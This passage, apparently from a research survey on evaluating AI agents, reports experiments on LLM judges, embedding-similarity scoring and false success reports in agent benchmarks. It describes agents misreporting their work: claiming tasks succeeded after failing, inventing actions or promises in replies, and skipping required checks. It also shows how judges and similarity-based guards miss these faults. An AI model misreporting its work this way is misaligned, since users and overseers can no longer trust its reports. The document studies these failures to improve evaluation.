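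Even descriptions of an agent's path can closely resemble the original problem. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) compared summaries of coding agents' trajectories with the bug reports the agents started from. The average cosine similarity was 0.714, against about 0.24 for a randomly chosen bug report. Each summary stated the task's goal, which accounts for much of the resemblance. A resolution summary also has to restate the problem, so some of its similarity to the gold summary comes from the engineer's message.

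### The tool-free baseline

An evaluator can measure how much of an agent's score comes from guessing by running the same model on the same problem statement without tools. The model writes a resolution summary in the usual format, and the evaluator scores it against the same gold summary. The difference between this score and the agent's normal score is the most that tool use can have added to the score.

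In this set-up, the model should see only what people knew when the fault was reported. *Diviner* (2026) points out that reports written after an incident often include conclusions that engineers reached later. The prompt should also ask for the most likely report. Otherwise the model may answer that it cannot check the network, and its low score would make the task look more dependent on tools than it is.

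*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test with multiple-choice questions whose answers lie in scientific papers that an agent is meant to find by following citations. Accuracy rose from 48.6 percent without tools to 82.5 percent with them for GPT-5.3 codex, from 18.3 to 56.4 percent for DeepSeek-chat, and from 31.7 to 64.8 percent for Gemma-4-31B. Random guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. Because GPT-5.3 codex answered nearly half the questions correctly without tools, its correct answers are much weaker evidence that it found the right paper than DeepSeek-chat's are.

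The baseline can also vary a lot within one benchmark. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models without tools solved 46 percent of 2,700 tasks overall, but 69 percent of the easy ones and only 16 percent of the hard ones. An average over all tasks would hide that correct answers to the easy ones provide very little evidence about tool use.

A cruder baseline, an agent that does nothing, can expose weak checks of the end state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test from Yao and colleagues. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, so doing nothing produces the same end state. On *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, an agent that gave one fixed reply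 and made no tool calls passed none of 397 tasks. A text score can pass this test too easily, since a fixed reply won't resemble many gold summaries. A stronger test uses a model that writes the best report it can without investigating.

Benchmark builders can also design tasks so that guessing fails. *ToolFailBench* (2026) contains 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so the final answer shows whether the agent used the result. A telecom version might describe symptoms that suggest a misaligned beam while the coverage map shows a different cause. An agent that skipped the map would usually write the wrong report. Such tasks would catch missing look-ups but not every process error. For example, an agent that recommended a change before drawing the map could still correct its summary before finishing.

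### Six faults with known effects

The tool-free baseline shows what a model can write without evidence, but not how a particular error affects a run's score. To measure that, an evaluator needs pairs of runs that differ only in the error. Mohammadi (2026) built such pairs in *trajectory-judge*.

The agent works at a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The written procedure requires it to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The simulation does not enforce these steps, so the refund tool, like a real payment system, will pay out even if the agent has not checked eligibility.

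A fixed script produced the correct runs, so no language model was involved in the agent's behaviour. To create each faulty run, a second program made one edit to a correct run and replayed the edited calls in a fresh copy of the simulation, so every tool result was genuine. The final set contained 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, or 400 runs in all.

| Fault | The edit | Refund or escalation still correct? | Reply changed? |
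|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that does not exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund was due | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds more than the check authorised | No | No |
| Early stop | Stops before acting and sends a holding message | No | Yes |
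| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi then asked language models to judge whether each run was faulty. The main comparison used one model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, as two different judges. The reply-only judge received the customer's request, the written procedure and the final reply. The step judge also received every tool call and result, and was instructed to check each one.

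### Why recall gave the wrong impression

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. For each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall was between 34 and 76 percent. It flagged the clean runs that the faulty ones came from just as often, because it received exactly the same text for both, so its recall does not reflect any ability to detect these faults.

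Paired discrimination exposes this. It is how often a judge flags faulty runs minus how often it flags the same runs without the fault. With $\hat{y}$ equal to 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat{y}(\text{faulty run}_i) - \hat{y}(\text{its clean version}_i)\big]$$

A perfect judge has a paired discrimination of 1, and a judge that flags both versions equally often has a paired discrimination of 0. The reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise, a recall of 50 percent, and 17 of the 50 clean versions. Its paired discrimination is therefore (25 − 17)/50 = 0.16.

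| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

(In this first round, 49 of the 300 faulty runs had no clean version among the 100 clean runs that the judges saw, so Δ leaves those out.)

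The reply-only judge's recall varied by fault because the faults occurred in different kinds of case, and the judge flagged replies in some kinds more often than in others. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 cases in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or misattributed order. The ignored-result fault can only occur when there is a restocking fee, so it occurred only in cases where the judge often flagged the reply anyway. A wrong tool can occur in any kind of case, so the judge's recall for that fault was lower.

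A later rerun confirmed that the recall figures meant little. With the same model, prompt and input on a newer version of the serving software, the reply-only judge's recall on these four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent. Its paired discrimination was zero in both runs.

Sorting the faults by severity would not have solved the problem. Before pairing, the reply-only judge seems to catch most of the serious faults, flagging 84 percent of those that led to a wrong refund or escalation and 45 percent of those that did not. After pairing, those figures drop to 39 percent and 5 percent, and the remaining detections all come from the two faults that change the reply.

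The zero result also applies to summary-similarity programs, because it follows from what the scorer reads. Such a program would compare the same reply with the same gold text in both runs and return the same score. If an evaluator set a pass mark, the faulty run and its clean version would both pass or both fail. The 34 to 76 percent range is not evidence about embeddings, since none of these judges computes a cosine similarity.

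The step judge, which did have the information, flagged all 200 runs with a reply-unchanged fault and none of the 100 clean runs. But with only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent (the upper end of the 95 percent interval), which matters when faults are rare.

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. If only 5 percent of a day's 1,000 runs were faulty, the reply-only judge would, at the measured rates, flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and about 314 of the 950 good ones. Only 9 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 85 percent in the test set. The step judge would flag about 43 faulty runs and, at its measured false-alarm rate of zero, no good ones. If that rate were actually 3.6 percent, it would also flag about 34 good runs, and only 55 percent of its flags would be right. An operator would need many more than 100 good runs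 to tell whether the rate is zero or 3.6 percent.

### What the judge reads and what it is told to do

The two configurations differed in both their instructions and what the judge could read. Mohammadi separated these factors in a second experiment, with predictions published before the runs began. It covered all four combinations and added the missing clean versions, so every fault was paired with one.

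| Judge reads | Judge's instructions | Clean runs flagged, of 141 | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 32 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 22 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

No instruction could make up for hiding the steps from the judge. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical text, which such models are known to do.) But showing the judge the steps wasn't always enough either. When its instructions asked only about the reply, it still flagged every skipped check and every wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. Those last two faults don't affect the refund, so a judge focused on the result has little reason to object to them. An evaluator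 who gives a judge the full log and asks whether the customer got a good answer should expect to miss errors of this kind.

### Invented promises, and a judge that flagged nearly everything

The step judge did worst on invented promises, a fault in the reply itself. In the first round it flagged only 9 of the 50 runs that contained one. It caught all eight runs with an invented sentence about a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used one of the other three invented sentences. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge marked all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

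By a keyword count, 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for these misses mentioned the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented claim and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge tripled the cost without helping, because most of the missed promises went unflagged in all three runs. An evaluator probably needs a separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the tool results, although Mohammadi did not test one. The result also rests on four sentences and one fairly small model, and a current frontier model might do much better. But even a better model could not detect an error that left the reply unchanged if it saw only the reply.

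A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the highest recall, flagging 99 percent of the faulty runs. But it also flagged every clean run, and its paired discrimination was −0.01. In 222 of its 297 correct detections, it also named the step where the fault was, so its explanations contained some information about the run even though its verdicts were practically useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones. Someone who read only the recall figure, or a few of its explanations of faulty runs, could have chosen this judge over the better one.

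### When a language model drives the agent

By design, 200 of the 300 injected faults left the reply unchanged. The program that injected them kept the scripted reply even when the agent had refunded a different amount than the reply stated. To see what happens without a script, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 refund cases under the same written procedure.

The agent's mistakes were different. Fixed rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 of the 60 episodes. In all 13, the agent stopped early, mostly in cases it should have escalated. None of its replies matched the script's wording. In all 20 replies that reported a refund, it stated the amount it had actually paid, so an overpayment would normally have shown up in the text.

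The reply-only judge did better on these episodes than its results on the injected faults suggested. It flagged 11 of the 13 faulty episodes, while the step judge flagged 6. In all seven that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The injected early stops were easier to recognise because they ended with an obvious holding message. The reply-only judge also had more apparent false alarms, flagging 18 of the 47 episodes that the rules had passed, compared with 4 for the step judge. Thirteen faulty episodes are too few to rank the two judges, especially as the same model was both agent and judge.

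This is the best evidence against treating unchanged replies as the normal case. In this small sample, every fault the rules detected was of a kind that changes what the agent tells the customer. The rules could detect invented arguments, skipped checks and ignored results, but found none. However, they could not detect the use of a wrong tool, which is one of the faults that leave no mark on the reply. A stricter rule that required the script's exact order also flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the other rules had passed.

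## Why do similarity scores miss errors that do appear in the summary?

The similarity score can stay high even when an error appears in the agent's summary. The score measures how much the summary has in common with the correct one, and a summary with one disastrous mistake can be nearly identical to it.

### Five errors and a paraphrase

Suppose an agent working on a misaligned beam should write this invented gold summary:

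> Cell 12 has weak coverage at its northern edge because the beam is misaligned. I checked the coverage map, then recommended reducing the downtilt by 2 degrees. I have not applied the change. I created a ticket for the field team.

Downtilt is the antenna's angle below the horizon, so reducing it sends the signal further. The table lists five incorrect versions of this summary and one correct paraphrase. The last column gives ROUGE-1, the word-overlap measure from Google's toolkit, because anyone can calculate it by hand. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

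| Change | What happens if someone relies on it | What it should cost | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "I have applied the change" | Engineers wait for an improvement that can't come | Fail | 0.99 |
| Reversed action: "increasing the downtilt" | Coverage at the edge gets worse | Fail | 0.98 |
| Wrong cell: "Cell 21" | A healthy cell gets the change | Fail | 0.98 |
| Changed order: "recommended reducing the downtilt by 2 degrees, then checked the coverage map" | The recommendation seems to rest on nothing | Fail, because either the agent acted before looking or its report is false | 1.00 |
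| Invented step: adds "I also audited the neighbouring cells" | The next engineer skips a check that nobody made | Fail, or at least a correction | 0.93 |
| Faithful rewording | Nothing | Nothing | 0.37 |

The faithful rewording reads: "A misdirected beam leaves poor signal on the north side of cell 12. Having mapped the signal, I proposed tilting the antenna up 2 degrees. Nobody has made that change yet. Engineers have a ticket."

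The only correct summary in the table gets by far the lowest score. Another version of the measure, ROUGE-L, accounts for word order by using the longest common subsequence. It lowers the changed-order summary's score to 0.88, but the rewording still can't score above 0.37, because a common subsequence can't be longer than the list of shared words.

Embedding models handle rewording much better than this. How much each of these edits would change the cosine similarity depends on the model, but measurements on other texts show that embeddings have a milder form of the same problem.

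### Why a shared topic counts for more than the truth

Embedding models learn what counts as similar from examples, which usually give texts credit for sharing a topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale behind a standard set of human ratings. Two sentences get 0 if they are on different topics, 0.2 if they share only a topic, 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 if they are completely equivalent. The scale has no separate score for contradiction, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are rated quite similar because they concern the same horse and the same property.

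Topic also matters most in search, one of the main uses of these models. Someone who wants to know whether engineers applied a change will find a report useful even if it says they didn't.

Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. A model that tracks meaning should place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. For pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the models placed the negation closer 23 percent of the time on average, and for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time.

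One of Cao's examples compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. The widest gap was 0.94 for the negation against 0.82 for the paraphrase.

Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people usually reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word and keeping the rest, while restating it faithfully means replacing most of the words. Frias measured this by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. A typical reversal scored about 0.72 against the original, and a full faithful rewrite scored about 0.06. Any measure that responds to wording will therefore tend to favour the reversal.

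A single word affects the similarity score even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, a sentence of more than 40 words saying that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This is one pair under one embedding model, so it shows only that a reversed meaning can score higher than a close paraphrase. But resolution summaries are often at least this long, and the word "not" can matter just as much in a ticket.

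Similarity scores can also miss wrong values. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared how 24 embedding models treat numbers. In 19 of them, similarity followed how numbers are written more closely than their size. A summary that reported 41 megabits per second instead of 4.1 might lose little of its score, since the digits match. A wrong cell number is even harder to detect, because its size has no meaning and "Cell 21" differs from "Cell 12" only in which cell it refers to.

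Even a model trained to detect factual changes can still miss these errors. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tuned an embedding model to ignore style and respond to factual changes. The tuning moved scores in the right direction in 98.5 percent of test cases, but the model preferred the faithful text in only 29 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the wrong text with similar wording still ranked first. Shared names and technical terms could outweigh an error in how the things named were related. The changed-order summary has this kind of error because it mentions the same map and the same recommendation and differs only in which came first.

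### What a threshold lets through

Frias also audited a drift guard, a component of a working agent system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It raises an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that deliberately broke the original meaning, and it flagged none of them. One of these, with a cosine similarity of 0.9608, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness.

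The threshold was partly at fault, since even the lowest-scoring broken rewrite had a cosine of 0.832. But a higher threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the test scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the broken ones. Even with a threshold chosen after seeing the answers, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

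The results also varied by type of error. The figures below give the chance that a faithful rewrite outscores a broken one. A figure of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at telling them apart, and a lower figure means the broken text scores higher more often.

| Type of error | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Softened obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
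| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but in these tests they were much worse at detecting changed quantities. This is a problem for telecom summaries, where the recommended action often includes a number. The two test sets contain only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so the exact figures could easily change.

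Embeddings from the better models contain some information about truth, but differences in wording easily outweigh it. Frias built another 80 pairs in which agreement and word overlap varied independently, and tested nine embedding configurations on them. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap with the original, the two strongest configurations ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 percent of the time. But when Frias compared reversals in similar wording with agreements in different wording, every reversal outscored every agreement in 13 of 18 tests.

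Which of these cases better matches the scoring of resolution summaries depends on how the agents write. If one agent fills in a fixed template, its good and bad summaries will have similar wording, and a strong embedding model may tell them apart reasonably well. If several models with different styles are scored against gold summaries in a single style, as in TelcoAgent-Bench, a wrong summary in the gold style can score higher than a correct one in a different style.

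Some software passes or fails an answer based directly on its cosine score. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building language model applications, includes an answer grader that accepts anything scoring 0.8 or more against the reference. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

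Frias's evidence comes from short instructions, mostly about software and clinical work, labeled by a single annotator, and it covers only one deployed system. Longer summaries may behave differently. An evaluator can test this with little effort by introducing the errors listed in the table into a few dozen gold summaries, writing a faithful paraphrase of each original, and counting how often the paraphrase scores higher than the version with the error. Frias looked for such test cases in the test suites of four framework components and found none.

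### Why 0.85 can be a low score

In practice, cosine similarity scores don't start at 0, so a reader will probably overrate a score of 0.85. In Cao's data, sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity mostly got cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family of models gave them between 0.6 and 1. The minimum score is probably higher for summaries of different telecom faults than for unrelated everyday sentences.

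Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, compared "History of diabetes" with "No history of diabetes" using three embedding models and got similarity scores of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. For "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", the scores were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. With a pass mark of 0.85, the diabetes reversal would pass under one model and the tumour reversal under two.

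A study of IT support shows how a compressed scale can mislead. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Based Incident Resolution Recommendation System for IT Support* (Toro Isaza, Nidd and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from four language models with answers that IBM's support experts had taken from official documents. It used BERTScore, which pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. Three of the models scored 0.86 and the other scored 0.87.

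Toro Isaza and colleagues call these scores rather low because, in practice, BERTScore with this embedding model ranges from about 0.85 to 0.95. A score of 0.86 is a tenth of the way up that range. With a different embedding model, the same answers scored between 0.58 and 0.64. Neither set of scores measures the share of answers that were right.

*Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) tested five versions of a support assistant on 400 past tickets from Purdue University's computing centre. It deals with the floor more openly by reporting, alongside plain cosines, a BERTScore rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about 0. Two language models also rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5.

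| System | Cosine | BERTScore, rescaled | Correctness, Qwen judge | Correctness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on old tickets | 0.736 | 0.269 | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| Same model without fine-tuning | 0.704 | 0.061 | 3.34 | 2.40 |
| Search over old tickets | 0.698 | 0.118 | 3.15 | 2.58 |
| Search over documentation | 0.659 | 0.021 | 3.18 | 2.38 |
| Fine-tuned model and documentation search combined | 0.649 | 0.041 | 3.00 | 2.32 |

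Barezi and colleagues write that cosine similarity "separates on-topic answers poorly". Their BERTScore used the same embedding model as IBM's main results, so much of the apparent gap between IBM's score of 0.87 and Purdue's 0.27 comes from the rescaling.

Rescaling makes differences between systems easier to see but doesn't show what caused them. The fine-tuned model had learned from texts written in the same style as the references, which Barezi and colleagues say accounts for part of its lead.

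### Rescaling against shuffled references

The standard BERTScore baseline uses unrelated general sentences. A benchmark about one field needs a stricter floor, which the evaluator can get by shuffling its own gold summaries. Each agent summary gets a score against its own gold summary and then against the gold summary of some other case. If *s* is the average score with the right references, *b* the average with the shuffled ones and *c* a realistic ceiling, the rescaled score is

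$$r = \frac{s - b}{c - b}$$

The ceiling can be 1, or it can be the score that a second expert's summary gets against the gold summary, since no agent should have to match the gold wording better than an expert does. Suppose an agent averages 0.85 (all figures here are invented). With a ceiling of 1, the agent has covered 70 percent of the distance from the shuffled score to the ceiling if the shuffled score is 0.50, but only 25 percent if it is 0.80. If the ceiling is instead a second expert's score of 0.92, the 25 percent rises to 42 percent.

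The choice of wrong reference determines what the test measures. Using a summary of a different fault tests whether the score depends on the diagnosis. To test whether it depends on the details, the wrong reference can be a summary of the same fault on a different occasion. Bariah and colleagues' dataset would suit this second test well, because each blueprint has 30 samples of one fault with different numbers. If an agent's summaries scored 0.85 against their own references and 0.84 against those of other samples from the same blueprint, the score would hardly depend on the measured values.

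An evaluator has to find the best cut-off for cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) again for every new dataset or embedding model. Kersting and colleagues found that it was 0.20 in a test on federal regulations and 0.42 in a test on books.

Rescaling similarity scores spreads them over a wider range but doesn't change how any two summaries rank. If a summary that reverses an instruction scored higher than a faithful paraphrase before rescaling, it will still score higher afterwards.

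### Would a better comparison of the texts help?

Barezi and colleagues note that ROUGE, a word-overlap score, rewards exact tokens, which matter in commands and error messages. An evaluator could go further and compare only the parts that must be exact, such as the cell number, the parameter and its new value. This would catch the wrong cell, but not a false claim such as "I have applied the change".

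Adjusting the embeddings may help with negation. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors, so Cao measured which terms best separated paraphrases from negations and gave them more weight. This significantly improved the models' handling of negation without retraining. But the weights come from examples of negation, and there is no obvious reason they should help with a wrong cell or an invented step.

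A fix can also look effective on one test set and fail on another. Frias tried to correct the drift guard by using word overlap as well as the cosine, and predicted that this would work. The revised guard scored 0.750 on one test set but 0.533, close to chance, on another written in a separate session. Replacing the cosine with a model trained to recognise contradictions led to a similar drop, from 0.831 to 0.533.

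#### Checking one claim at a time

A more promising approach splits the gold summary into separate statements and checks whether the agent's summary supports, contradicts or omits each one. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical answers. It labels each statement as must-have or nice-to-have and gives the must-haves more weight. The weighted share of supported statements measures completeness, and the shares of contradicted and missing statements measure error and omission respectively.

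The checker must be accurate at this particular task. On a medical test with three possible verdicts, an embedding model was right 23.4 percent of the time, worse than random guessing. GPT-4o was right 59.9 percent of the time, and a model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the purpose was right 89.8 percent of the time.

The gold summary for cell 12 contains six statements that an operator would call must-haves: the weak coverage, its cause, the map check before the recommendation, the recommendation, the change's pending status, and the ticket. A seventh statement, that the ticket goes to the field team, is nice to have. If each must-have counts 2 points and the nice-to-have counts 1, the total is 13. The summary that falsely reports the change as applied contradicts one must-have, so it scores 11/13, or 0.85.

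Someone who reads only the average would find it no more alarming than a cosine of 0.85. But the evaluator can also see which statement failed and can reject any summary that contradicts a must-have statement.

The summary with the invented audit of neighbouring cells still scores 13/13, because the audit contradicts nothing in the gold summary. To catch it, the evaluator must also check each of the agent's statements against the gold summary. Even that check shows only that the gold summary doesn't mention an audit, not whether the agent made one.

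#### Judges with a reference

A language model can grade an agent's summary by comparing it as a whole with a reference summary. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) uses this method for incident summaries that agents write from large log files. The judge model reads the question and both summaries, then uses a rubric with seven dimensions to choose one of five labels, from mismatch to strong match.

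Iakovlev and colleagues tested the judges before relying on them. For each of ten incidents, they produced one summary for each level of the scale. The best was a paraphrase of the reference, the next three were increasingly damaged versions of it, and the worst was the reference from a different incident, much like a shuffled baseline. GPT-5.2 chose the right label for 90 percent of these 50 summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 62 percent.

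With so few examples, the true figure for GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent, and real agents may make subtler mistakes than those introduced deliberately. In the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 was too strict about harmless extra details, and changing its instructions didn't help. Iakovlev and colleagues therefore averaged its marks with those of Sonnet, which was more lenient but missed more real errors. The two judges ranked the agents almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

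This kind of judge can also give separate scores to parts of a summary that cosine similarity combines into one number. The best agents scored close to full marks for the diagnosis, but typically between 0.7 and 0.8 for tracing how the incident developed and for supporting their claims with evidence.

Judges don't always agree, however. At Purdue, the Gemma judge rated the fine-tuned model well above the untuned one, while the Qwen judge rated it slightly below. Both judges also tended to rate longer answers as more complete, although their instructions said that length was not a merit.

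#### When there is no single right summary

All these methods assume that the gold summary is the right thing to compare with. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption for Airbnb's support cases, which they consider too complex to have one gold summary. The assumption can also fail for the Purdue tickets, where many references record what staff did for one user, such as changing an account. An answer that correctly explains the documented procedure can therefore still score low.

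An evaluator can collect several references for each case and keep the highest score. This is fairer to summaries that are correct but unusual. It also gives wrong summaries more chances to resemble one of the references, so the shuffled baseline needs the same number of references.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each summary with the original conversation instead of a reference, then checked its verdicts against an expert's on 522 cases. On truthfulness, GPT-4o found 73 percent of the faulty summaries, and 41 percent of the summaries it flagged were faulty. Human annotators did worse on both measures, at 46 percent and 33 percent. These readings assume that the reported scores are for detecting faulty summaries, which were rare.

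The transcript of a support conversation contains most of what happened. The trajectory is the equivalent source for an agent. Without the trajectory, even a perfect claim checker would mark "I checked the coverage map" as supported when the agent had never opened it.

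## How often do reported successes conceal failure or broken procedure?

How much a false line such as "I checked the coverage map" matters depends partly on how often agents write one. One 2026 study counted agents that reported success after failing, and another counted agents that reached the right result improperly. Neither study compared closing messages with gold summaries, so their figures show how many errors a summary score would need to catch, but not how many it would miss.

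It helps to ask separately whether the end state is right and whether the agent kept to the required procedure, which here includes telling the user the truth. The four invented runs on the misaligned beam fit into the table like this:

| | Procedure kept | Procedure broken |
|---|---|---|
| **End state right** | Sound success (run A) | Corrupt success (runs B and C) |
| **End state wrong** | Honest failure, in which the agent says it couldn't finish | False success if the agent reports the task as done (run D), otherwise a plain failure |

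A reliable check of the end state would expose every false success but no corrupt successes.

### Claims that the database contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false success in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' customer-service test. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed to produce the required end state in 1,730 runs.

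Advani sorted these failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of phrases. "Has been processed" counts as a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counts as an admission of failure. A message that matches both lists or neither counts as unclear. A human reader checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5 percent.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
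|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

(The last three columns are shares of the failures. The paper also gives the retail rate as 48 percent.)

These rates are nearly half, but the share of all success reports that were false is lower because most runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11 percent of the claims in airline tasks and 12 percent in retail tasks were false. The true shares are probably higher, since some successful runs end with the agent correctly refusing a request.

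GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13 percent of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79 percent, even though it is trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that the model tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

Some of these agents may have described their actions accurately. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains how this can happen. An airline's cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists, then cancel it even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The tool returns no error, and the agent truthfully tells the customer that the reservation is cancelled. Advani's labelling rule counts this as a false success because the message contains a claim and the end state is wrong.

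### Why the rates differ so much

The telecom tasks concern a customer's phone, and only the customer can carry out some of the steps. The simulated customer can also see whether the phone works, and so is likely to correct an agent that announces a repair too early. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 cases.

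The phrase lists may explain part of the low telecom rate. They suit refunds and bookings, and a closing line such as "Your mobile data is working again" matches neither list. But even if every unclear telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be 21 percent, less than half the rate in the other two domains.

The low rate may not apply to agents that diagnose network faults. In TelcoAgent-Bench, an engineer receives a summary that mentions a ticket, but nobody in the conversation can see whether the ticket exists. Like an airline customer waiting for a refund, the engineer can't see the result during the conversation, as a customer holding a phone can.

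Advani's highest rate comes from AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, or 75.8 percent.

Much of the difference between this figure and the airline and retail rates arises because this figure leaves out another 1,042 runs, in which the same agents stopped without writing any status. The airline and retail rates include failures in which the agent's message was unclear. If all 1,042 runs failed, as seems likely, false success accounts for 49 percent of the failures, close to the airline and retail rates.

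The AppWorld rate also comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which failed much more often. By Advani's counts, these agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71 percent of those reports were false. The rate covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani excluded the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

### What language model judges made of the same runs

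An operator without access to the end state might ask a language model to read each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judge models and several sets of instructions on 295 of the τ²-bench runs.

The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

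The best result from any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.576 with the message included and 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

The judges relied heavily on how the agent described its result. When Advani compared false successes with admitted failures, three of the judges scored the confidently worded runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these tasks had been completed, so the difference should have been close to zero. As in Mohammadi's test, seeing the whole trajectory did not prevent judging errors.

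A much simpler program detected false successes better than the judges did. It counted single words and pairs of words, gave more weight to those that were rare across runs, and learned from labelled examples which words and pairs were associated with false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If an operator had time to review only a tenth of the runs, the program would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, though half of the program's flags would be wrong.

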